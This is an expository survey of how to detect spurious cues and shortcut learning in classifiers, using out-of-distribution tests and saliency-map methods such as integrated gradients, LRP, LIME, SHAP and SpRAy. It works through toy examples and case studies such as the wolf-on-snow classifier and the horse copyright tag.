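OODSelect finds examples but doesn't identify the cue. At the new camera site in Terra Incognita, the pictures it selects include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those it rejects include centred bobcats in daylight. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest daylight as a possible cue.

For the X-rays, they compared the patients' records. Scans without a finding made up 39% of the selected subset and 38% of the full set, so the algorithm had not simply picked out one class. A category of less common conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, was more frequent in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). The subset also differed in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. These differences could help in looking for a cue, but they are too small to show that the models relied on any of them.

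The researchers also asked AI models to describe how the selected pictures differed from the rest. The descriptions included "extreme weather conditions" for PACS, whose test set consists of sketches, and "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, which contains birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The researchers judged the method unreliable. Some cues, such as those in tissue slides, may also have no simple description.

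Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a correlation, such as the one between occupation and gender, can persist in both the training data and the new data and still harm the people who don't fit it. Someone who only wants high average accuracy could reasonably argue that a correlation isn't spurious if it still helps on new data as a whole, but whether the average is enough depends on whom the errors affect.

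It is less clear how often the average hides such failures. The preprint's abstract said the upward line "is often" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples, while Salaudeen and colleagues wrote "can be" in the published version. The more cautious wording fits the results better, because the subsets cover less than a third of the examples in four of the seven test sets, and the evidence for a fifth test set depends on a few unusual models.

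### Frequency patterns that survive in ImageNet variants

OODSelect looks for examples on which a shortcut may have failed. Another approach is to identify the shortcut first and then check which test sets still contain it, as *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) did for frequency patterns.

The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves describe broad changes in brightness, and high-frequency waves describe fine detail such as fur. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these waves that is enough for a model to recognise a class. People can't easily see such a cue because it is spread across the whole picture.

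Wang and colleagues search for these shortcuts in stages. They divide the frequencies into blocks, remove all but a random 60% of the blocks from a sample of training pictures, and measure how well the model still recognises each class. They repeat this with many random selections and keep the best ones for each class. Each later stage does the same within those selections, using smaller blocks. After six stages, about 5% of the frequencies (0.6⁶) remain.

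They then filter test pictures in the same way. If the model still recognises more than a chosen share of a class's pictures, they count that class as affected by a shortcut. Testing groups of frequencies together is also faster than removing them one at a time. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they put the computing time at 198 hours, compared with an estimated 8,500 for an earlier method.

Wang and colleagues found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet. Most of the shortcuts corresponded to textures. They could help on OOD test sets that largely preserved texture, but they hindered the models on sets of drawings, cartoons and other renditions. A high score on a test set that preserves texture therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise objects by shape.

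ImageNetV2 has the same limitation. Its makers imitated ImageNet's selection process, so textures should predict the labels about as well as they did in the original. We would therefore expect the upward line on ImageNetV2 whether or not the models depend on texture.

The filtering test shows that a few frequencies are enough for a model to recognise a class, but it doesn't show that the model needs them. A model that can recognise a zebra from its stripes alone might also recognise one from its outline alone. A tester would also want to know how often the model gives the same label to filtered pictures of other classes, since a model that called every heavily filtered picture a zebra would label all the zebras correctly. Some of these patterns may also be legitimate features that drawings lack, since stripes are arguably part of what makes an animal a zebra.

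### Shared shortcuts in question answering

The same problem occurs with text. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about a passage. Such a model might take a shortcut by choosing the phrase nearest to words the passage shares with the question. If the question writers for two datasets tended to reuse words from the passage, the shortcut would work on both.

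Štefánik and colleagues compared models' OOD scores with their reliance on previously documented shortcuts. OOD datasets varied widely in how well they predicted this reliance, and some predicted it less accurately than an ordinary i.i.d. test. The researchers attribute this partly to shortcuts shared by the training and OOD datasets. A dataset from a new source is therefore not necessarily a better test for shortcuts than held-out data from the original one.

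### Predicting accuracy without labels

Developers often have plenty of new data but no labels for it, so researchers have designed methods to estimate a model's accuracy from predictions on the unlabelled data. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold using labelled validation data, then estimates accuracy as the share of new examples above the threshold. Baek, Jiang and colleagues, in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, point out that accuracy on the line helps developers choose a model but doesn't give its OOD accuracy without labelled OOD data. They also found a similar line for how often pairs of models agree, which developers can measure without labels and use to estimate accuracy.

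When a model relies on a shortcut, its confidence and its agreement with other models can both be misleading. A model that identifies birds by their background can be very confident that a duck in a forest is a landbird, and a second model with the same shortcut will give the same wrong answer.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation between the models' predicted scores and their true accuracies, and counted a method as effective if this correlation exceeded 0.7. For the three datasets with strong spurious correlations, it used only the group on which models usually do worst: waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, blond men in CelebA (celebrity photographs), and ill women in CheXpert (chest X-rays).

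The table includes a third method, confidence optimal transport (COT), which compares the mix of labels a model predicts for the new data with the true mix in the validation data. CIFAR-10-C consists of CIFAR-10 pictures with added blur, noise and similar damage.

| Test set | ATC | Agreement | COT | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 5 |
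| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.96 | 1 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.92 | 0 |
| CheXpert | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 1 |

On the last three datasets, COT ranked the models almost backwards. The shortcut is one likely reason, and the difference in class mix between the validation and test data is another. Waterbirds make up about 22% of the Waterbirds validation pictures but 100% of this test group. A perfect model would label every test picture "waterbird", which is far from the validation mix, so COT would predict a poor score. If a model mislabelled 78% of the pictures as landbirds, its labels would match the validation mix and COT would predict an excellent score.

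Yu and colleagues tested whether the failures came from having only one class in each group or from spurious correlations. They applied five methods that don't need a mix of classes, including ATC and agreement, to one class of PACS at a time. Like the Waterbirds and CelebA groups, these contain a single class, but they lack the strong spurious correlations. The average rank correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 for every class, so having only one class doesn't explain why these methods did so badly on Waterbirds and CelebA. They conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures.

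Nine of the ten methods were effective on NICO++, even though its backgrounds vary widely. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the relation between pictures and labels changes little in that dataset. None of the methods was effective on Terra Incognita, so they can also fail on datasets that weren't designed to have a strong spurious correlation. To find out whether a model uses a shortcut, a developer still needs labelled examples in which the cue doesn't match the label.

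## How does a saliency map estimate what a model used?

The tests described so far need new or edited pictures with known labels, but a saliency map needs only the model and one input. An algorithm called an attribution method computes the map's scores, which software usually displays as a coloured overlay, or heatmap. If a classifier labels a picture "dog" and the highest scores are on the grass, a developer has reason to suspect a shortcut.

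Each saliency map explains a single prediction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) distinguishes such local explanations from global ones, which describe how a model behaves in general. To learn about the whole model, people have to examine many maps, which some researchers sort by clustering.

A part of a picture can contribute to a prediction in several senses, and each sense leads to a different formula. A small example makes the differences easy to check. Suppose a model calculates its score for "dog" as

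f = min(1, d + g)

where d is the evidence for a dog and g is the evidence for grass. A picture of a dog on grass has d = 1 and g = 1, so f = 1. The score is saturated, meaning that extra evidence no longer raises it. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used the same function with unnamed inputs to show how some attribution methods can miss both of them.

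### Methods based on gradients

The simplest map uses the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it as

M(pixel) = max over colour channels of |∂S/∂x|

where S is the score for the chosen class and x is the pixel's value in one colour channel. The user runs the picture through the network once, then uses backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, to work back from the score to the pixels.

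In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but it behaves almost linearly for very small changes to a picture, and the gradient gives the weights of that linear approximation. A high value means that a small change to the pixel affects the score a lot. In the dog example, d + g = 2, so slightly lowering d or g still leaves the score at 1, and the gradient is zero for both.

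Gradient maps of photographs often look noisy, with bright dots scattered over the picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that this is because gradients can fluctuate sharply between pictures that look identical to people. Their method averages the maps of n copies of the picture, each with different random noise:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

The SmoothGrad paper reports good results when the noise had a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. The maps were judged by eye, so a cleaner map isn't necessarily more accurate. SmoothGrad doesn't help with the dog score. With a noise level of 0.2, d + g would have to fall by about 3.5 standard deviations to leave the flat region, so the average gradient is still almost zero.

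Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this problem with integrated gradients, which cover a whole range of inputs. The user chooses a baseline x′, such as a black image, and gradually blends it into the actual picture x. The score for pixel i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. In practice, the computer averages the gradients at 20 to 300 evenly spaced points and multiplies the average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this sum and using more points if it is too far off.

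With a baseline of d = 0 and g = 0, the dog score rises steadily until α = 0.5 and then stays at 1. The gradient for each input is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Dog and grass therefore get 0.5 each, and these add up to the score's full rise from 0 to 1.

### Methods that work back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the final score and divides it among the neurons in the layer before, then repeats this for each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give the basic rule as

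R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

R_j is the relevance of neuron j. z_ij is neuron i's contribution to neuron j, which is neuron i's activation times the weight of the connection. z_j is the sum of all these contributions plus neuron j's bias, a constant learned in training. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 4, no bias, and two inputs that contribute 3 and −1. The contributions sum to 2, so the inputs receive 3/2 × 4 = 6 and −1/2 × 4 = −2. The total relevance is still 4, and the −2 counts as evidence against the class.

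If z_j is close to zero, the shares become very large. One remedy is to add a small constant to the denominator. Another is to divide the relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, using weights α and β that sum to 1. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy, so a reader needs to know which rule produced a map.

For networks made of piecewise-linear functions, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that LRP gives the gradient multiplied by the input. By the basic rule, dog and grass therefore both get zero. With α = 1 and β = 0, the answer depends on how the network calculates the score. For non-negative inputs, these two networks always give the same output:

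f = 1 − max(0, 1 − d − g)

f = max(0, d + g) − max(0, d + g − 1)

In the first network, the constant 1 gets all the relevance, so dog and grass get zero. In the second, they get 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider such differences a defect, because they think attributions should depend only on the function a network computes. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad among the methods that meet this condition, and LRP and DeepLIFT among those that don't. DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues' method, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. With a reference of zero, though, it gives dog and grass 0.5 each in both networks.

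Grad-CAM works back only as far as the last convolutional layer. This layer produces many feature maps, small grids that record where in the picture a learned pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine them in two steps:

w_k = average over all grid cells of ∂S/∂A_k

Grad-CAM = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A_k)

A_k is feature map k, and w_k measures how strongly the class score S depends on it. The second step adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, since regions with negative values probably belong to other classes. Software then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the picture.

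The resulting map is coarse. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last grid typically has 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells for a 224 × 224 pixel picture. Each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels, so a small hospital tag would be hard to distinguish from its surroundings. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps are usually noisier.

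If d and g were the averages of two feature maps, both weights would be zero and the Grad-CAM map would be blank. This result depends on where the saturation occurs. If the network's class score were d + g and a later step limited it to 1, Grad-CAM would highlight both the dog and the grass.

### Methods that remove parts of the input

Occlusion requires no access to the inside of the model. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a picture and recorded the model's output at each position:

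score of a patch = f(picture) − f(picture with the patch covered)

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" tested whether a network was recognising the object or using its surroundings by covering different parts of an image. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

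The size of the square limits the map's detail, and each position requires another run of the model. For a 224 × 224 pixel picture, moving a 32-pixel square in steps of 8 pixels takes 25 × 25 = 625 runs. In the dog example, covering either the dog or the grass leaves the score at min(1, 1) = 1, so the map assigns zero to both. Covering both at once lowers the score to 0, but a tester who covers one part at a time would not see this.

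LIME removes many parts together. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide a picture into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. They make copies with random sets of super-pixels greyed out, run the model on each copy, and fit a simple linear model g to the results by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is a copy of the picture x with some super-pixels removed, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which super-pixels remain. D is the distance between the copy and the original, so π gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of g are the saliency scores. In 2016, explaining one prediction of the Inception network took about 10 minutes.

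The dog example has four possible copies, and all score 1 except the one with neither dog nor grass. If the copies have equal weight, the best linear fit is 0.25 + 0.5 × dog + 0.5 × grass. If each removal halves a copy's weight, both coefficients drop to 0.33. They approach zero as π concentrates the weight on copies closer to the original, because those copies all score 1.

Super-pixels are unsuitable for cues that extend across the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", whose behavior no set of present or absent patches can explain. The same applies to the faint camera traces and frequency patterns that networks can use as shortcuts.

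Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to model inputs under the name SHAP. For M features, such as super-pixels, the value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other features. This is the same as adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the score changes when feature i is added. For the dog score, there are two orders. Adding the dog first gives the dog 1 and the grass 0, while adding the grass first does the opposite. Both features average 0.5.

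Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores plus a base value for when no features are known must add up to the model's output. Missing features must score zero. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other features, that feature's score must not fall.

Calculating Shapley values exactly for M super-pixels uses 2^M combinations, which is 1,024 for 10 super-pixels but more than a quadrillion for 50. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of combinations. It uses a regression like LIME's, but with weights that make the coefficients equal to the Shapley values.

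| Method | Access needed | Baseline or fill | Work per map | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradients | None | One backward pass | Pixel |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | None | About 50 backward passes | Pixel |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Chosen by the user | 20 to 300 backward passes | Pixel |
| LRP | Weights and activations in every layer | None to choose | One backward pass | Pixel |
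| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients at a convolutional layer | None | One partial backward pass | Grid cell |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | Usually grey | Often hundreds of runs | Size of the square |
| LIME | Outputs only | Grey, black, blur or average colour | Often thousands of runs | Super-pixel |
| Shapley values | Outputs only | Fixed values or averages from data | Up to 2^M runs, usually sampled | Chosen feature |

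### Why correct maps can disagree

For the same picture and the same model, the gradient and occlusion give the grass zero, while integrated gradients and Shapley values give it 0.5. None of these results is a mistake, because the methods measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and occlusion measures the effect of removing one part while everything else stays. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the total rise in the score from the baseline among the parts of the picture.

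The table compares the dog score with two other formulas that also give a dog on grass a score of 1. The saliency scores shown are for the grass, and the dog has the same scores. The LIME column uses the version of LIME in which each removal halves a copy's weight.

| Formula for the dog score | Output for grass alone | Gradient | Occlusion | LIME | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
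| min(1, d + g) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (d + g) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| d × g | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values produce the same map for all three models, although the models behave very differently on an empty field. The gradient and occlusion distinguish the models, but they give the grass its lowest saliency in the first model, the only one that labels an empty field a dog with certainty. Occlusion shows whether the model's score depends on the grass when the dog is also present. In the first model it doesn't, because either the dog or the grass is enough to produce a high score.

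A zero on a map therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores a cue. A tester could expose the first model's shortcut with pictures of grass without dogs, for which d = 0, g = 1 and the score is still 1. Covering everything except the grass would also work, since the score would stay at 1. Pictures of dogs indoors wouldn't help, because the model classifies those correctly.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also give different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole score of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path and so alone determines the result. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the score stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues think the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

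### Reading a map

Each saliency map is for a particular class. In a picture of a cat and a dog from Selvaraju and colleagues, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for the class "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". A bright region on the cat is a warning sign only in the map for "boxer". With some methods, the map barely changes with the class. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values as it passes gradients backward through the network, produced nearly identical maps for the two classes.

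When a model makes a mistake, comparing the maps for the predicted class and the correct one is useful. Smilkov and colleagues scale both maps to run from 0 to 1, then subtract one from the other.

What the map highlights also depends on whether it explains the class score or the final probability. Simonyan and colleagues use the score, since a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. For example, a map for the probability of "dog" might highlight something that is only evidence against "wolf".

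In maps from LRP and integrated gradients, the sign of a value generally shows whether that part of the input raised (positive) or lowered (negative) the score. In a gradient map, the sign shows whether making a pixel brighter would raise or lower the score. Smilkov and colleagues note that a dark ball on a bright background can therefore have a negative gradient, while a white ball on a dark background can have a positive one. They found that absolute values gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs, but taking absolute values removes the direction of the effect.

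Empty areas can also be evidence, so a high score on blank paper isn't necessarily a sign of a shortcut. Bach and colleagues explain that a handwritten "1" is recognisable partly because it lacks the horizontal bar that would make it a "7".

Saliency maps have no standard colour scheme. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* marks evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue. Sundararajan and colleagues use green for supporting evidence and red for opposing evidence in their retinal images. In Zeiler and Fergus's maps, blue marks the most important places, where covering the picture lowered the probability most.

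The colour scale can exaggerate small effects. Bach and colleagues divide one of their maps by its largest absolute value, so its strongest point has a value of 1 or −1. Scaling every map this way makes one whose highest score is 0.005 look as vivid as one whose highest score is 0.5. Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. Capping makes the map easier to see but hides how extreme those pixels are.

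People may also reject a correct map because it isn't what they expected. Domeniconi and colleagues describe a model that detects tumours by a small cross at the bottom of the X-ray. A map that highlights the cross looks wrong to someone who expects it to highlight the tumour, but it correctly shows what the model used.

### Choosing a baseline

To measure how much a part of a picture contributed, a method has to compare it with something else. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest first deciding what to measure differences against. They use a black image for white handwritten digits, because black is the normal background. For DNA sequences, they use either the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

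Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal of its own. A low score alone isn't enough. Tiny changes to a picture of a microscope could bring its score for "elephant" to zero, but a map that used the altered picture as its baseline might show traces of those changes.

With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients always gives black pixels a score of zero, because it multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline. The map could therefore never highlight a black mark on an X-ray, even if the model relied only on that mark.

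The choice of baseline can change the whole result. If the baseline for the dog score is half-strength grass and no dog (d = 0, g = 0.5), integrated gradients assign 0.33 to the dog and 0.17 to the grass. If the baseline is full-strength grass and no dog (d = 0, g = 1), both get zero, because the score is already 1 at the baseline and there is no increase to divide between them.

Methods that remove parts of an image have the same problem, since something has to fill the gap. *GLIME* (2023) lists black, a blurred version and the average colour as common fills for LIME. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) connects the choice of baseline to the general question of what it means for a feature to be missing. For example, replacing grass with its average colour leaves a green patch, so a model that detects green might give nearly the same score as before.

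Lundberg and Lee instead handle missing features by taking the model's average output over the data, given the features that remain. This can hide a shortcut. Suppose half the pictures show a dog on grass, the other half show neither, and the model uses only the grass, scoring 1 when it is present and 0 when it is not. The average score is 0.5. Knowing that there is a dog raises the expected score to 1, because every dog in the data is on grass. Averaged over both orders of revealing the two features, the dog and the grass get 0.25 each, although the model ignores the dog.

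To simplify the calculation, Lundberg and Lee also let users treat the features as independent. The dog then gets zero and the grass gets 0.5, which correctly describes this model. But the calculation now includes dogs without grass and grass without dogs, which were not in the data. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such combinations could distort the attributions.

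## Which spurious cues have saliency maps uncovered?

Saliency maps have exposed classifiers that recognised wolves by snow, horses by a copyright tag, boats by the water around them and aeroplanes partly by blank borders that a program had added to the pictures. A map alone only suggests that a classifier relies on a cue, so in the best-documented cases researchers also added or removed the cue and confirmed that the prediction changed.

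### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a faulty classifier to test whether people would notice the fault. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 other pictures, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

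Ribeiro et al. showed ten predictions from a husky-or-wolf classifier to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The two mistakes were a husky on snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME maps and answered again.

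| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Twelve students suspected the background without seeing any maps, probably because the two mistakes served as a small OOD test. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without maps, so part of the change may come from the second look. The cue was also unusually easy to see, and the classifier used almost nothing else.

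### The tag on the horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found the copyright tag, which nobody had planted, while comparing two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 classes that researchers had used as a benchmark for years. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the local patterns in several areas of a picture and passes the summaries to a linear classifier.

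The network and the Fisher vector classifier did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks the right pictures first) of 81.6% and 80.5%. But the network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

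When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier classified the picture as a horse. These edits covered only a few examples, but the researchers also split the test set's horse pictures by whether they had a tag. The Fisher vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the network detected similar shares of both.

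The maps revealed similar cues in other classes. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water below them and treated boats that hid the water as evidence against the label "boat". It classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. To compare the classifiers across whole classes, the researchers divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. A ratio of 2 would mean that highlighted pixels outside the box counted, on average, twice as much as those inside it. The network had much lower ratios than the Fisher vector classifier in most classes.

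Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The Fisher vector classifier handles each area of a picture separately, which makes a rule like "tag at the bottom left" easy to learn. It also had only a small training set, whereas the network had already learned from related ImageNet classes, such as zebras.

### Too many maps to look at

Inspecting saliency maps one by one can reveal a cue only if the sample includes pictures that contain it. If a cue appears in a fifth of a class's pictures, ten randomly chosen pictures will include none with the cue about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If it appears in 1% of them, even 100 randomly chosen pictures will include none with the cue about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Checking 100 maps for each ImageNet class would require looking at 100,000 maps for a single model.

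Ribeiro and colleagues proposed choosing a small set of explanations that together cover the features that matter in many predictions. This is straightforward for text because the same word appears in many documents. But a super-pixel in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another, so they left images for future work.

### Sorting the maps by similarity

Lapuschkin and colleagues' answer was spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person needs to look at only a few from each group. It works on one class at a time:

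1. Compute an LRP map for every picture in the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. The researchers used 20 × 20 cells, and grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. Build a similarity graph, in which each map is a point. Join two maps if either is among the k maps most similar to the other. With n maps, the researchers set k to log(n).
4. Embed the maps, which means giving each one a short list of coordinates based on its connections in the graph.
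5. Cluster the maps by these coordinates.
6. Inspect some maps and pictures from each cluster and decide whether the model is using the intended feature.

The coordinates come from a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

L = D − W

W contains the strength of the connection between each pair of maps, and D has each map's total connection strength on its diagonal. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one for each map, that is only rescaled when multiplied by L. Its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.

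Suppose that maps 1 and 2 highlight a tag, maps 3 and 4 highlight a horse, and a connection of strength 1 joins each pair. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each separate group. The eigenvectors for the zeros can be written as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so both tag maps have the coordinates (1, 0) and both horse maps have (0, 1). Real groups are rarely completely separate. If a weak connection of strength 0.1 joins maps 2 and 3, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1. The large jump after the second value, called an eigengap, still indicates two clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues rescaled L so that they could compare classes of different sizes.

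The analysis found four clusters in the Fisher vector classifier's saliency maps for horses. One contained horses with riders, and another contained hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. The other two contained tags, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. Clustering the photographs themselves grouped them by colour and composition and did not separate out those with tags.

SpRAy also found a spurious cue in the neural network, which had looked sound until then. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its edge pixels. In aeroplane photographs, this usually produced plain blue strips, and one cluster of maps highlighted those strips. The researchers had inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

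They then changed the padding. Filling the strips with random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and mirroring or cropping the picture lowered it too. On pictures without aeroplanes, sky-blue strips raised the score. The borders influenced the network's score, but it didn't depend mainly on them to recognise aeroplanes.

### Where the clusters do not match the cue

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy can recover group labels, which many repair methods require. They trained small networks on 1,000 pictures per dataset and computed the maps with a variant of LRP. In one version of each dataset, the cue agreed with the label in 98% of the pictures, which left 10 exceptions in each class. The table shows how many pictures the clustering marked as exceptions and how many of those were marked correctly. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides, and Squares contains artificial pictures of a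 small square on a plain background.

| Dataset and class | Spurious cue | Marked as exceptions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, dark square | Brightness of the background | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, bright square | Brightness of the background | 11 | 9 |
| CelebA, not smiling | Strength of a watermark | 30 | 6 |
| CelebA, smiling | Strength of a watermark | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, tumour | Colour cast from the hospital | 11 | 8 |
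| Camelyon17, healthy | Colour cast from the hospital | No usable clusters | – |
| CelebA, blond and not blond | Gender | No usable clusters | – |

The clusters were reliable only for the artificial squares. A weak shortcut can't explain all the failures, because SpRAy also produced no usable labels for another version of the smiling dataset, where only one class had rare exceptions and the network's worst-group accuracy was 1.0%.

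These conditions were harder than those in the original study, where the horse tag was either present or absent and appeared in about a fifth of the class. Delzer and Bender's watermark was in every picture at varying strength, and the exceptions made up only 2% of each class. Ten varied pictures may be too few to form a recognisable cluster.

Even the successful results took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the maps and drew the clusters by hand. They also had to try different network layers, and the best choice depended on the dataset. For background brightness, a middle layer worked better than a late one. Maps that looked clear to a person didn't necessarily cluster well. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have reproduced their results.

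Some of the "wrong" clusters may have revealed other spurious cues. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped slides with a black bar across part of the image, all of which showed healthy tissue. In the blond dataset, it grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the networks used these features. Even if the networks did use them, clusters that fail to recover a particular label are a poor substitute for group labels.

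### Searching ImageNet for spurious features

Clustering maps one class at a time is laborious for a dataset as large as ImageNet. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, had people judge individual neurons instead. They used a ResNet-50 that had been made robust by training on pictures altered to fool it, because neurons near the end of such a network often respond to patterns that people can recognise. The layer they studied has 2,048 neurons, so for each class they kept the five with the highest importance:

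importance = (neuron's average activation on pictures predicted as the class) × (its weight in the class score)

Singla and Feizi showed Mechanical Turk workers the five pictures that activated each neuron most, with heatmaps of where it responded. They also showed versions of the pictures that a program had altered to activate the neuron even more. The altered pictures helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered picture exaggerated the wires. Five workers judged whether each neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi counted the feature as spurious.

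In 232 classes, the workers judged 160 of 1,160 features to be spurious, including fingers for the class "band aid". *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes and reported 630 spurious features out of 5,000, with at least one in 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five features were spurious. The search covered only five neurons per class in one network, so other networks may use cues that are missing from the list.

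Judging five pictures per feature was enough to label many more. For each class, Singla and Feizi took the 65 pictures that most activated a neuron and used that neuron's heatmaps to mark the relevant regions. In a second study, workers confirmed that the heatmaps still showed the same feature in 95% of cases. The extension to all classes was less reliable for spurious features (86.8% confirmed) than for features of the object itself (96.5%).

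These marked regions can be used to test other models. Singla and Feizi added noise to either the spurious regions or the object and measured how much accuracy fell. For the class "drake", noise on any of the spurious features lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, while noise on any feature of the bird lowered it by less than 5. Across four standard networks, they found no significant difference between the drop from noise on spurious regions and the drop from noise on objects.

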